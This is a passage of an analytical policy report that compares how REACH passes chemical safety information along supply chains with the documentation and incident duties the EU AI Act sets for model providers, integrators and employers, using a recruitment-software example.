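Even a clear fall in disease wouldn't show that safety data sheets were responsible, because REACH also removes substances from use. Taxell and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that companies used much less of the substances that came under authorisation, and their interviewees said that authorisations and restrictions often led firms to stop using a substance. Other studies link legal exposure limits to lower exposure. If the paint maker replaces a toxic solvent because of a restriction, the painter breathes less of it even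 if nobody at the shop has read the data sheet.

Otten and colleagues suggest studying individual REACH requirements separately, and following companies as they begin to apply REACH to a new product. Such a study could compare repair shops that use the same paint, give some of them a clear instruction sheet and the others the usual documents, and measure the air in both groups. This would produce results sooner than a study of cancer, which would take decades. Because all the shops would use the same paint, a switch to a safer product could not explain the results.

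## What has been tried to improve the flow of information under REACH?

Regulators and industry have known about most of these problems for over a decade. They first worked together to try to produce better documents, and later planned to change the law. For one group of chemicals, the EU instead required workers to complete training.

### Describing each use once

In 2013, ECHA and industry set up a joint programme to improve chemical safety assessments and exposure scenarios. It included the Exchange Network on Exposure Scenarios (ENES), a forum where manufacturers, users and national authorities worked on shared methods.

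One of its aims was to give manufacturers realistic information about how people use their substances. A trade association draws up a use map, which describes its members' typical tasks and working conditions, and registrants base their assessments on it. Suppose 40 paint makers buy from the same 12 solvent manufacturers. If every paint maker described spraying to every manufacturer, they would send 480 descriptions, probably with many small differences. With a use map, their association writes one description that all 12 manufacturers can use.

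The programme also produced a catalogue of standard phrases for wording the scenarios and an electronic format for sending them between companies' computer systems.

ECHA commissioned an outside evaluation after about two and a half years. *Interim Evaluation of the CSA programme, roadmap and Exchange Network* (Money and Northage, 2016) drew on questionnaire responses from 56 people from industry and 15 from national authorities in ten countries, and on interviews with some of them. Of the industry respondents, 93% considered the programme relevant to their needs, and over 85% considered use maps useful. The electronic format was the least popular product, and more than half saw limited use for it at the time.

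These results probably make the programme look better than it is. Over 90% of the respondents were already involved in it, and about a third of the industry participants spent more than 20 days a year on it. People who give a programme that much time are likely to consider it useful. ECHA, which helped run the programme, designed the questionnaire with input from the evaluators.

Even this sympathetic group had doubts about whether the work helped the people who handle chemicals. Among industry respondents, 68% agreed that it would save companies the cost of poor communication, but only 55% agreed that it would make advice on safe use more available and useful. Several thought registrants got most of the benefits. Small firms wanted simple instructions, and some complained that suppliers had made matters worse by attaching an exposure scenario for every ingredient in a mixture.

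The authorities were more pessimistic. Only three of their 15 respondents thought that most downstream users could understand and process exposure scenarios. Seven expected users to be able to do so within ten years, by 2026, and three thought this was unachievable, particularly for very small companies. Six years after the survey, the TNO team was still meeting end users who had never heard of exposure scenarios.

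Money and Northage found that some safety data sheets now had better and more consistent scenarios. But not every sector had adopted the tools, and many documents existed only in English. They recommended that the programme put less effort into new tools and more into getting companies to use the existing ones. They also recommended testing whether the methods for mixtures produced information that end users found helpful.

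According to Cefic, the programme's standard phrases and electronic format are now part of eSDScom, an industry package for exchanging safety data. A company can use it if its suppliers and customers do too, but no company is required to.

### Action 3 of the 2018 review

The third action in the European Commission's 2018 review of REACH was to make extended safety data sheets easier to use and better in quality. The Commission's *CARACAL Paper on REACH Review Action 3* (2020) repeats the review's cautious wording, in which the Commission "encourages" more sectors to adopt common formats and software, and "will consider" minimum requirements for the content of exposure scenarios. The only firmer promise was to ask ECHA for a method of preparing safety data sheets for mixtures.

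By 2020, the Commission and ECHA had a more ambitious plan, with work scheduled until 2025. Every safety data sheet would contain a core set of mandatory information on the substance and its safe use. Suppliers would send it in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data so software can recognise it. Use maps would give everyone in the chain the same descriptions of tasks, and software tools would help formulators and end users process what they received.

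In the solvent example, the manufacturer's file would label 100 milligrams per cubic metre as the DNEL for breathing and 90% as the minimum effectiveness of the extraction. The paint maker's software would read both figures, combine them with those for the other ingredients, and help work out precautions for the finished paint. The repair shop would then receive only the advice on spraying. At present, someone at the paint maker has to find these figures in a dozen documents and type them in.

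Twelve member states, Norway, two groups of workplace safety experts and several industry associations commented on the plan. They generally supported it, but some of their objections were serious:

- **Faulty sources.** One respondent argued that reliable sheets for mixtures depend on reliable sheets for substances, which don't exist because no regulatory process targets the safety reports behind them. The respondent suggested that ECHA check the information more thoroughly at registration and then publish the sheets. ECHA agreed about the problem and was willing to consider better checks, but had no plans or mandate to collect and publish safety data sheets.
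- **Vague wording.** Further standardisation could make the advice even less specific. ECHA replied that standardisation was only a means of delivering advice specific to each activity.
- **Unread files.** Another comment was that people read less of the information they receive as more of it becomes electronic. Others wanted paper or PDF versions to remain available, and thought that training and workshops would do more good than further formal requirements.
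- **Untested assumptions.** One respondent wanted to know why existing information wasn't getting through the chain before anyone designed a new system. ECHA said that the review had already identified many of the reasons.

Faulty sources seem to be the most serious problem, because an electronic system would also deliver a manufacturer's mistakes to every paint maker much faster. Software can detect a missing figure or a contradiction between two sections, but it can't detect that a toxicologist chose the wrong study. The system would deliver corrections faster too. That would help with updates, which about a fifth of suppliers had no routine for sending.

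The plan also postponed difficult decisions, such as whether the format would be compulsory, who would build the software, and what recipients would have to do with the advice. Most national authorities didn't support a dedicated subgroup to oversee the work because they were short of staff. Oversight therefore stayed with the Commission's existing expert group on REACH. The Commission and ECHA chose an enlarged version of ENES, the voluntary network whose earlier products had not spread widely enough, to do the technical work.

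### Who wanted a digital data sheet?

Article 31(8) of REACH lets suppliers provide a safety data sheet on paper or electronically. In a 2022 paper on the planned revision of REACH, the European Commission suggested deleting the words "on paper or" and then developing a common electronic format. It saw no need to decide yet whether that format should be mandatory. Commission officials were still proposing a harmonised format in April 2025, according to ChemLinked's *EU REACH Revision Faces Industry Backlash at CARACAL-54* (2025).

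The companies that would have to process XML files were among the strongest supporters of making the format compulsory. For *Report on the EU REACH rapporteurship*, two members of the Dutch parliament, Kostić and Koekkoek (2025), interviewed trade associations, public bodies, researchers and campaigners about the revision of REACH. Dutch associations for makers of mixtures, such as paints and detergents, wanted a compulsory XML format because it would save their members a lot of work. Earlier research had found that safety data sheets are the largest part of REACH's total cost to small and medium-sized firms. CEPE, the European paint and ink makers' association, asked for a Commission-backed standard for importing data sheets and for permission to distribute them to professional users by QR code. CLEPA's *Joint paper* reports that car industry associations wanted XML used along the whole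 supply chain.

But support for "electronic" data sheets could mean different things. DUCC, a group of associations representing downstream users, backed compulsory electronic delivery on condition that PDFs and emails still counted. This would spare small suppliers from buying new software, but the paint maker would still have to copy figures out of documents by hand, since a PDF is laid out for people to read.

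ECHA told Kostić and Koekkoek that a harmonised format was possible but needed broad industry support, which industry could show by submitting its own proposal. But many of the organisations involved thought ECHA would have to take the lead. People had been suggesting such a format since at least 2015. An XML file is of little use until a firm's suppliers and customers can handle it, so each firm has a reason to wait for the others. A legal requirement would have solved this, and the revision was the obvious opportunity to introduce one.

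### Why the Commission dropped the revision

The revision covered far more than data sheets. The April 2025 proposals would also have limited registrations to ten years, required companies to notify ECHA of polymers, and let ECHA revoke registrations that broke the rules. Cefic said the package would "massively increase the administrative burden" and that calling it simplification was absurd. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, disputed the industry's complaints about cost, arguing in *Too little, too late* that REACH accounted for less than 3% of regulatory costs in Cefic's own data.

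On 26 September 2025, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the assessment for the REACH revision. IFRA's *REACH revision* (2025), from the fragrance industry's association, cites unnamed sources who said the board found too little justification for the proposal and too little analysis of its effects on competitiveness. CIRS's *EU REACH 2.0 Faces Further Delay Due to Negative Opinion* (2025), from a consultancy, says instead that the board was concerned about unresolved risks to health and the environment. IFRA's account is more plausible, though second-hand, because the problems CIRS lists, such as slow restrictions and incomplete registrations, look more like reasons for revising REACH than faults in an impact assessment.

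Environment ministers discussed the delay in October. Member states asked the Commission to go ahead with the revision, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*, but Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall could not give them a date. On 27 April 2026, Roswall told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal. *EU REACH regulation* (Ranger, 2026) quotes the reason: "At a point where we need certainty and predictability, that would not be helpful." The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision and called for less bureaucracy. National Law Review describes the decision as a response to growing pressure from political parties and member states, notably Germany.

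Critics blamed lobbying for the delay. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted 93 meetings of Commission members with industry and 14 with civil society groups. Industry had more access, but the figures don't show why the Commission changed its position. There was also a reasonable case for delay, since companies would have had to adapt to new registration rules while energy costs were high.

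These larger disputes kept the digital data sheet from going ahead. Kostić and Koekkoek had noted that communication between companies offered significant opportunities for simplification but was getting little attention.

Some changes are still possible through comitology, a procedure in which the Commission amends the annexes of REACH with committees of national experts. *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules* (Weizman, 2026) describes the plan to use this procedure as a power grab because it excludes the European Parliament. Annex II sets out what a safety data sheet must contain, so the Commission could probably amend it to introduce minimum requirements for exposure scenarios. However, the supplier's right to send the sheet on paper is in Article 31, which can only be changed through ordinary legislation.

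Roswall promised details of the simplification within months, according to CDX's *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026). By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not followed up with an annex change on how suppliers communicate safe use. EU ministers approved simpler chemical labelling rules in November, as The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reports, but those rules belong to a separate law.

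### Training for diisocyanates

Car repair shops often use two-part paint with a hardener that may contain diisocyanates. These chemicals can make a person's immune system react to them, after which even a tiny exposure may cause an asthma attack. Scientists have not identified an exposure level that is safe for everyone. When the EU restricted diisocyanates under REACH in 2020, it estimated that they caused more than 5,000 new cases of occupational disease a year.

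Since 24 August 2023, nobody may use a product containing 0.1% or more diisocyanates at work without first completing training on how to use it safely. The supplier must print this requirement on the packaging and make sure customers can get suitable training in their own language. The employer must keep proof that each worker completed the training, and workers must renew it at least every five years.

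The training depends on the job. Everyone learns how diisocyanates harm people, how exposure happens, and how to use ventilation and protective equipment. A painter who sprays in a ventilated booth also needs an intermediate course, and one who sprays in the open air or with only natural ventilation needs an advanced one.

This rule doesn't rely on the painter finding the right page of a safety data sheet. It is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can ask for a certificate, whereas checking that a workplace follows an exposure scenario may involve testing the extraction system. The 0.1% threshold also gives manufacturers a reason to reformulate their products, since customers don't need the training for products below it.

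A certificate shows only that someone completed a course. The painter may know why the mask matters and still leave it off when a customer is waiting, much as experienced staff at the Dutch electrical company sometimes forgot their safety glasses. Training every user of every hazardous chemical this way would also be very expensive, so the approach makes most sense for substances that cause serious harm in ordinary workplaces.

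It will be hard to tell whether the training has reduced asthma. Records of occupational disease are poor, and any fall in cases could be partly due to new exposure limits. The EU adopted its first binding limits for diisocyanates in 2024, and member states had until April 2026 to put them into national law.

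## What does the law now require AI firms to tell one another?

Like REACH, the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires firms to inform the next firm in the chain, but it divides the work differently. REACH requires a solvent manufacturer to assess the uses it supports, whereas the AI Act requires a model provider to describe its model and the integrator that builds recruitment software on it to assess the risks of using it for hiring. Because recruitment is a high-risk use, the integrator has many more duties than an ordinary model provider.

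Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them and changed several of the articles on information. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the changes marked.

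### From the model provider to the integrator

Under Article 53(1)(b), a model provider must prepare documentation for firms that intend to build on its model, keep it up to date and make it available to them. The documentation must give these firms a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII:

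- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system that firms can build it into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and how the provider distributes the model
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- how the model works with other hardware and software, and what a firm needs in order to integrate it
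- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the provider selected and prepared it

Much of this would help an engineer connect the model to a product. Annex XII doesn't list error rates, test results or the languages in which the model works well. If the model misreads dates in Portuguese CVs, its provider could complete every item without mentioning the problem. The general duty to explain the model's limitations should still cover the problem if the provider knows about it. But Article 53(1)(b) doesn't require the provider to test the model for recruitment, and the provider may withhold trade secrets.

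The provider keeps fuller technical documentation, including evaluation results, for the authorities. Article 53 doesn't give the integrator a right to see that version.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documentation if they publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. An integrator can then test the model as much as it likes, but has to find many of the limitations itself. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

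### The Code of Practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help model providers comply. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that combines items for integrators and authorities and marks who should receive each one (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the main aim is to get critical information to both groups while preserving confidentiality.

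Authorities receive the items meant for them only on request, and only those they strictly need. They may ask, for example, to check a high-risk system built on another company's model. A national inspector examining the recruitment software could therefore obtain information about the model that the software's maker has never seen.

Signatories also promise to answer integrators' requests for further information, normally within 14 days, if the integrator needs the information to understand the model and comply with the Act. The recruitment software company could ask how accurately the model reads Portuguese dates. If the provider has never measured this, the Code doesn't clearly require it to do so. A chemical supplier asked to cover a new use, by contrast, has to assess that use or give reasons for refusing.

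A provider that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with Article 53, but has not committed to the 14 days. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that only a harmonised standard, written by the European standards bodies at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

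### If the integrator retrains the model

The integrator that Punzi and colleagues describe uses the model as supplied. Another integrator might train it further on old CVs and hiring decisions, which raises the question of who must then document the model.

Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A firm that becomes a provider in this way has a provider's duties only for the modification. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) and Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* both discuss the guidelines.

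Few integrators will come near this. Suppose the original developer trained the model on 5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and the integrator trains it further on 200,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each. If every token takes the same amount of computing, the integrator would have to use about 1.67 trillion tokens to reach a third. It has used 200 million:

$$\frac{1.67 \times 10^{12}}{2 \times 10^{8}} \approx 8{,}300.$$

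The integrator would need to do over 8,000 times as much training to become a model provider. This computing threshold spares small firms from documenting a model they didn't make, but computing power is a poor measure of how far a model's behaviour has changed. A small amount of training can weaken a safeguard or teach a model to prefer the kind of applicant that a company hired in the past. As the provider of a high-risk system, the integrator still has to deal with these effects, but a firm building a product outside the high-risk categories has no such duty.

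### From the integrator to the employer

The integrator must supply instructions for use with its recruitment software. Article 13 requires these to state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people and what input data it needs. The instructions must explain how people should oversee the system, what maintenance it requires, and how to collect and interpret its logs (automatic records of its operation).

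This is much closer to an exposure scenario than Annex XII is, because it describes the limits of a product in a particular use. Suppose the integrator's tests show that the system gets employment dates wrong in 2% of English CVs and 15% of Portuguese ones. The integrator should give both figures in its instructions, and could tell employers to have a recruiter check the dates in Portuguese CVs before using the ranking. It can write this only if it has run the test or received the result from the model provider.

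Article 26 then requires the employer to follow the instructions. It must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Applicants have no right under this article to see the instructions, so someone whose dates the system misread may not know what to complain about.

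The Act also has a general rule on staff knowledge, but it is much weaker than the compulsory training for diisocyanates. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support staff in developing it, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A recruiter could attend a general talk on AI and still not know to check Portuguese dates.

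### From the employer back up the chain

The employer has to monitor the system and, where relevant, send information to the integrator. If the employer has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the integrator or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. Article 72 requires the integrator to collect and analyse information on the system's performance throughout its life, including information from employers. The amending law gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan.

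If a serious incident occurs, the employer must immediately inform the integrator first, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 73, the integrator must also report it to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Systematically rejecting Portuguese applicants because of misread dates might qualify if it amounted to unlawful discrimination, but a single mistake probably wouldn't. An employer that sees only the shortlist may not notice either problem.

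Under these duties, reports go no further than the integrator and the authorities. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that Article 73 doesn't require other firms in the chain to cooperate in the investigation. A model provider has to help only as far as a separate article on supplier agreements covers it. Under REACH, by contrast, each firm must pass a user's report of a new hazard up to its own supplier, at least on paper. A recruitment software company that discovers the date problem has good reason to tell the model provider, since only the provider can repair the model. But Articles 72 and 73 don't require it to, and other integrators using the same model may each have to discover the problem for themselves.

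### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 moves the provider's duties to another firm in three situations. A firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the original text, and the July amendments did not change these three situations.

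An employer could become the provider of an AI system without expecting to. Suppose a human resources manager asks the office chatbot, which its maker offered as a general assistant, to rank a pile of CVs. Schnurr thinks that using a general system in a high-risk area would probably count as changing its purpose, which would make the employer the provider. The employer would then need its own risk management, technical documentation and assessment of whether the system complies. A repair shop is in a similar position when it uses a chemical in a way its supplier's exposure scenario doesn't cover, except that REACH excuses many businesses that use only small amounts from writing a safety report. The AI Act allows smaller firms to use simpler paperwork but doesn't excuse them for using a system only a little.

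The original provider normally has to help. The amending law now specifies that this includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. An integrator would also want a model provider to disclose known failure modes, but Annex XII doesn't mention them.

However, a provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the chatbot's terms rule out high-risk uses, the employer that ignores them still becomes the provider but can't demand the documentation. The original provider doesn't have to give reasons for ruling out those uses, whereas a chemical supplier must give reasons when it refuses to cover a use.

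### The agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. The original wording, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 25.4*, covered the supply of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The July amendment added AI models to that list, which removes any doubt that the recruitment software company needs such an agreement for its model.

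Parliament and the Council also attached fines to the duties in Article 25(2) and (4). A firm that breaches them could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

The Act requires the agreement to follow the generally acknowledged state of the art but doesn't otherwise specify what it should contain. One integrator might negotiate access to test results in every language it sells in, and another might accept a link to the provider's website. The second agreement would be hard to defend if the integrator needed more information to comply, but an integrator that buys a small amount of access from a very large model provider has little power to insist on better terms.

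It isn't always clear who has to sign the agreement. An integrator often reaches a model through a cloud company and has no contract with the model's developer. Schnurr argues that the duty should apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and that each of them should get what it needs from its own suppliers. Chemical suppliers pass on safety data sheets in this way, but Article 25(4) refers only to the maker of the high-risk system and its suppliers, and leaves exchanges further up the chain to private contracts.

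Schnurr also thinks suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct shows they had accepted such a use. Article 25(4) has no such exception. The proposal would protect a web search company that doesn't know an AI recruitment agent is calling its service, but it would also let a model provider exempt itself by adding a clause to its terms. Schnurr is solely responsible for the paper's views, but the research programme behind it had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which would benefit from a narrower duty.

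The law treats open-source models oddly. Article 25(4) exempts open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models. The developer of an open-source general-purpose model may therefore owe integrators no documentation under Article 53, but still need a written agreement with any integrator that uses the model in a high-risk system. Some of those integrators will have downloaded the model without contacting the developer.

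The European Commission could settle some of this with model contract terms, which its *Recital 90* describes as voluntary. By early December 2026, it had apparently issued none. Its *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public bodies buying finished systems, and carry a disclaimer that they don't represent an official position. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines that the Commission planned to develop in 2026, including ones on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification.

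The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) address the prior question of which systems count as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. In recruitment, a tool that turns CVs into structured data might qualify, even though the dates go wrong at that step. A tool that scores applicants would not, because systems that profile people are always high-risk when used for a listed purpose. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. If the CV-reading tool is exempt, its maker could still owe information, as a supplier, to the company that builds the scoring system.

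### When the duties apply

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Documentation duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including recruitment |
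| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The rules for AI used in recruitment were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Parliament and the Council postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

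For now, the law requires the model provider in the recruitment chain to document its model, but doesn't yet require the integrator to write the instructions that would use this information. The integrator also has a weaker case for requesting more information, because the high-risk duties it would cite don't yet apply. It can still argue that it needs to understand the model's limitations.

The amending law postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13, 25 and 26 and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. It does not name Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incidents, which are in another chapter. These two articles have formally applied since August 2026, but presumably have little effect while the rules that define a high-risk system are on hold.

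Many products will be exempt even after December 2027, because the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. If the integrator lawfully sells its software to one employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to others without meeting the new requirements. How long the exemption lasts will depend partly on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, because model providers regularly retire old versions. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

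Enforcement is also split between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises the model provider and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A national authority supervises a separate company that sells recruitment software. If the model provider sold its own recruitment software, the AI Office would normally supervise both the model and the software. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It is unclear whether the Commission will put as much effort into the quality of documents for integrators.

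### Colorado's version

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, focuses on the relationship between the developer of a high-risk AI system and the organisation that deploys it. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in 2025 legislators failed to agree on changes and postponed it to 30 June 2026. Its terms remained in dispute, so the 2024 text is a useful example of how to write a disclosure duty but not a reliable guide to what a developer in Colorado must disclose today.

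That text required developers to disclose foreseeable uses and known harmful ones, the system's limitations, and known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. They also had to explain how they had evaluated the system, how the deployer should and should not use it, and how the deployer should monitor it. For the recruitment software, this information would have largely overlapped with the EU's instructions for use.

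The most interesting difference concerns problems that emerge later. A developer had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and all known deployers and other developers of the system if it discovered that the system had caused, or was likely to have caused, discrimination, or if it received a credible report of this from a deployer. If one employer credibly reported that Portuguese applicants were missing from its shortlists, the developer would have to tell the other employers it knew were using the system. Ninety days is a long time in a hiring season, but the developer had to tell employers even if they didn't ask.

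### Product liability

The EU's new product liability directive (Directive 2024/2853), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, gives suppliers another reason to describe their products' limits. It lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but it does not cover free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

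The maker of a component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product if a defect in the component made the whole product defective. Components can be physical or digital, so this could apply to a model in an AI system as well as a solvent in paint. The component's maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's maker.

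When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its instructions and warnings and its reasonably foreseeable use. A model provider that clearly warns integrators about unreliable date reading is in a stronger position than one that doesn't, but the warning won't necessarily protect it if everyone could foresee that customers would ignore it. The provider also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

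However, the directive would do little for the job applicant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A painter injured by a defective product could claim, but an applicant who lost an interview because of a misread date generally could not, since neither lost earnings nor discrimination is enough on its own. The applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

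## What do AI providers pass down in practice, and how much of it survives?

An integrator that builds on a leading closed model usually has four kinds of document to work from. The system card reports the tests the provider ran before release. The usage policy sets out what customers may not do with the model. Developer documentation explains how to connect to the model, and a changelog records later changes.

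*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine model providers, including a forty-page system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one of more than 200 pages for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results. The results the paper describes mostly concern misuse and refusals. OpenAI scores GPT-5 on avoiding unsafe output, Google reports how refusal rates changed in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Meta covers cyberattacks, weapons and child safety for Llama 4. A recruitment software company could not learn from results of this kind how often a model misreads dates in Portuguese CVs.

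Usage policies address hiring more directly. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 had a similar rule that also named employment. The system that Punzi and colleagues describe would apparently satisfy both, since human resources staff make the final decision. But a recruiter who reads only the shortlist never sees applicants who were rejected because the system got their dates wrong. Neither policy specified how many rejected applications someone should read, or what errors to look for. The solvent manufacturer, by contrast, specified that extraction must be at least 90% effective, rather than just asking for "ventilation".

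### When the model changes but its name doesn't

A system card describes the model the provider tested, which may not be the one customers are using. All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offered dated or otherwise versioned names, and five documented how to keep a product on one fixed version. Customers can also use a general name, or alias, which the provider redirects to newer versions. Only two providers published a central list of the versions their aliases currently point to. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

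Suppose the recruitment software company tests its product in March, calling the model through an alias. It finds errors in 2% of employment dates and puts that figure in its instructions. In June the provider points the alias to a new model. The instructions now give the old model's error rate, and the employer has no way of knowing.

Changelogs are of limited help. Eight of the nine providers kept one, but the entries mostly covered new models and prices. Only three or four providers (the paper gives both numbers) documented changes in how existing versions behave, and two flagged the changes that affected safety.

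Even a fixed model version can behave differently depending on where the integrator buys it. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own service does not. Hosting companies may also run a model at lower numerical precision, which can affect its output. Of seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall checked, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used. When Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, Amazon's Bedrock service kept listing it for 143 days.

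Every provider's usage policy covered its whole service rather than a particular version of a model, so the policies read more like rules of conduct for customers than findings about a product. An exposure scenario limits the spraying of a solvent based on the manufacturer's calculations for that solvent. But an integrator reading a usage policy can't tell whether a restriction reflects a known weakness in the model, a legal concern or the company's values.

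An integrator can run its own tests, and probably should. Six of the nine providers had terms restricting benchmarking or competing uses, although only Cohere's named benchmarking. The other five had clauses about competing products, which should not stop a recruitment software company from checking a model for its own use. But these clauses could discourage an independent laboratory from publishing comparisons that many small integrators would find useful.

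One person did all of Abraham and Bucknall's scoring, though a second checked the evidence. They also looked only at public material, and providers may well tell large customers privately before changing a model they use.

### Scores for disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of whether a company discloses particular information. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

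The average had been 58 a year earlier, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. The drop is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because they had replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, made some of the others stricter, and scored a different set of companies. The inspection figures for safety data sheets had the same problem. Some companies did become less transparent, however. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

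About a third of the index concerns what happens after a model leaves its developer. These are the average scores for the main parts:

| Part of the index | Average score |
|---|---|
| Measures to reduce risks in products built on the model | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Policy on how the model should behave | 67% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Who uses the model, and in what products | 29% |
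| Data on usage | 25% |

All 13 companies disclosed which uses they permit and prohibit. The highest figure, 75%, is less helpful for hiring than it sounds, because much of the part it refers to concerns deliberate attacks on a model and the detection of AI-generated content.

Some other gaps in the index matter more to the recruitment software company. Eight of the 13 developers disclosed nothing about the properties of their training data, including how much of it was in each language. A language breakdown would at least have warned the integrator to test Portuguese carefully. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time. (Abraham and Bucknall's figure of seven out of nine comes from a later study of a different sample of companies.) None disclosed how far its test material overlapped with its training data, so an integrator can't tell whether a high test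 score reflects ability or memorization.

The low scores for usage suggest that providers also get too little information back from deployers. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, reported that they lack important information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. This puts them in much the same position as a solvent manufacturer that has never seen the repair shop where its product is used. The index gives a company credit for admitting this gap and naming who does have the information, so Writer's full marks for usage data may partly reflect a clear account of what it doesn't know.

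Companies that sell mainly to other businesses generally disclosed more. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places. Wan and colleagues also classify Amazon as a company of this kind, but it scored only 39. They suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of the model's risks. If so, integrators have some influence over the information they receive, at least from suppliers that need their business.

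### From the model to the product

Much less information is public about the products that integrators build. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It covered products available at the end of 2025, including 11 advertised for automating business work such as human resources, sales and customer support. Almost all the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those three developers scored between 35 and 46 on the transparency index, so product makers were already receiving incomplete information.

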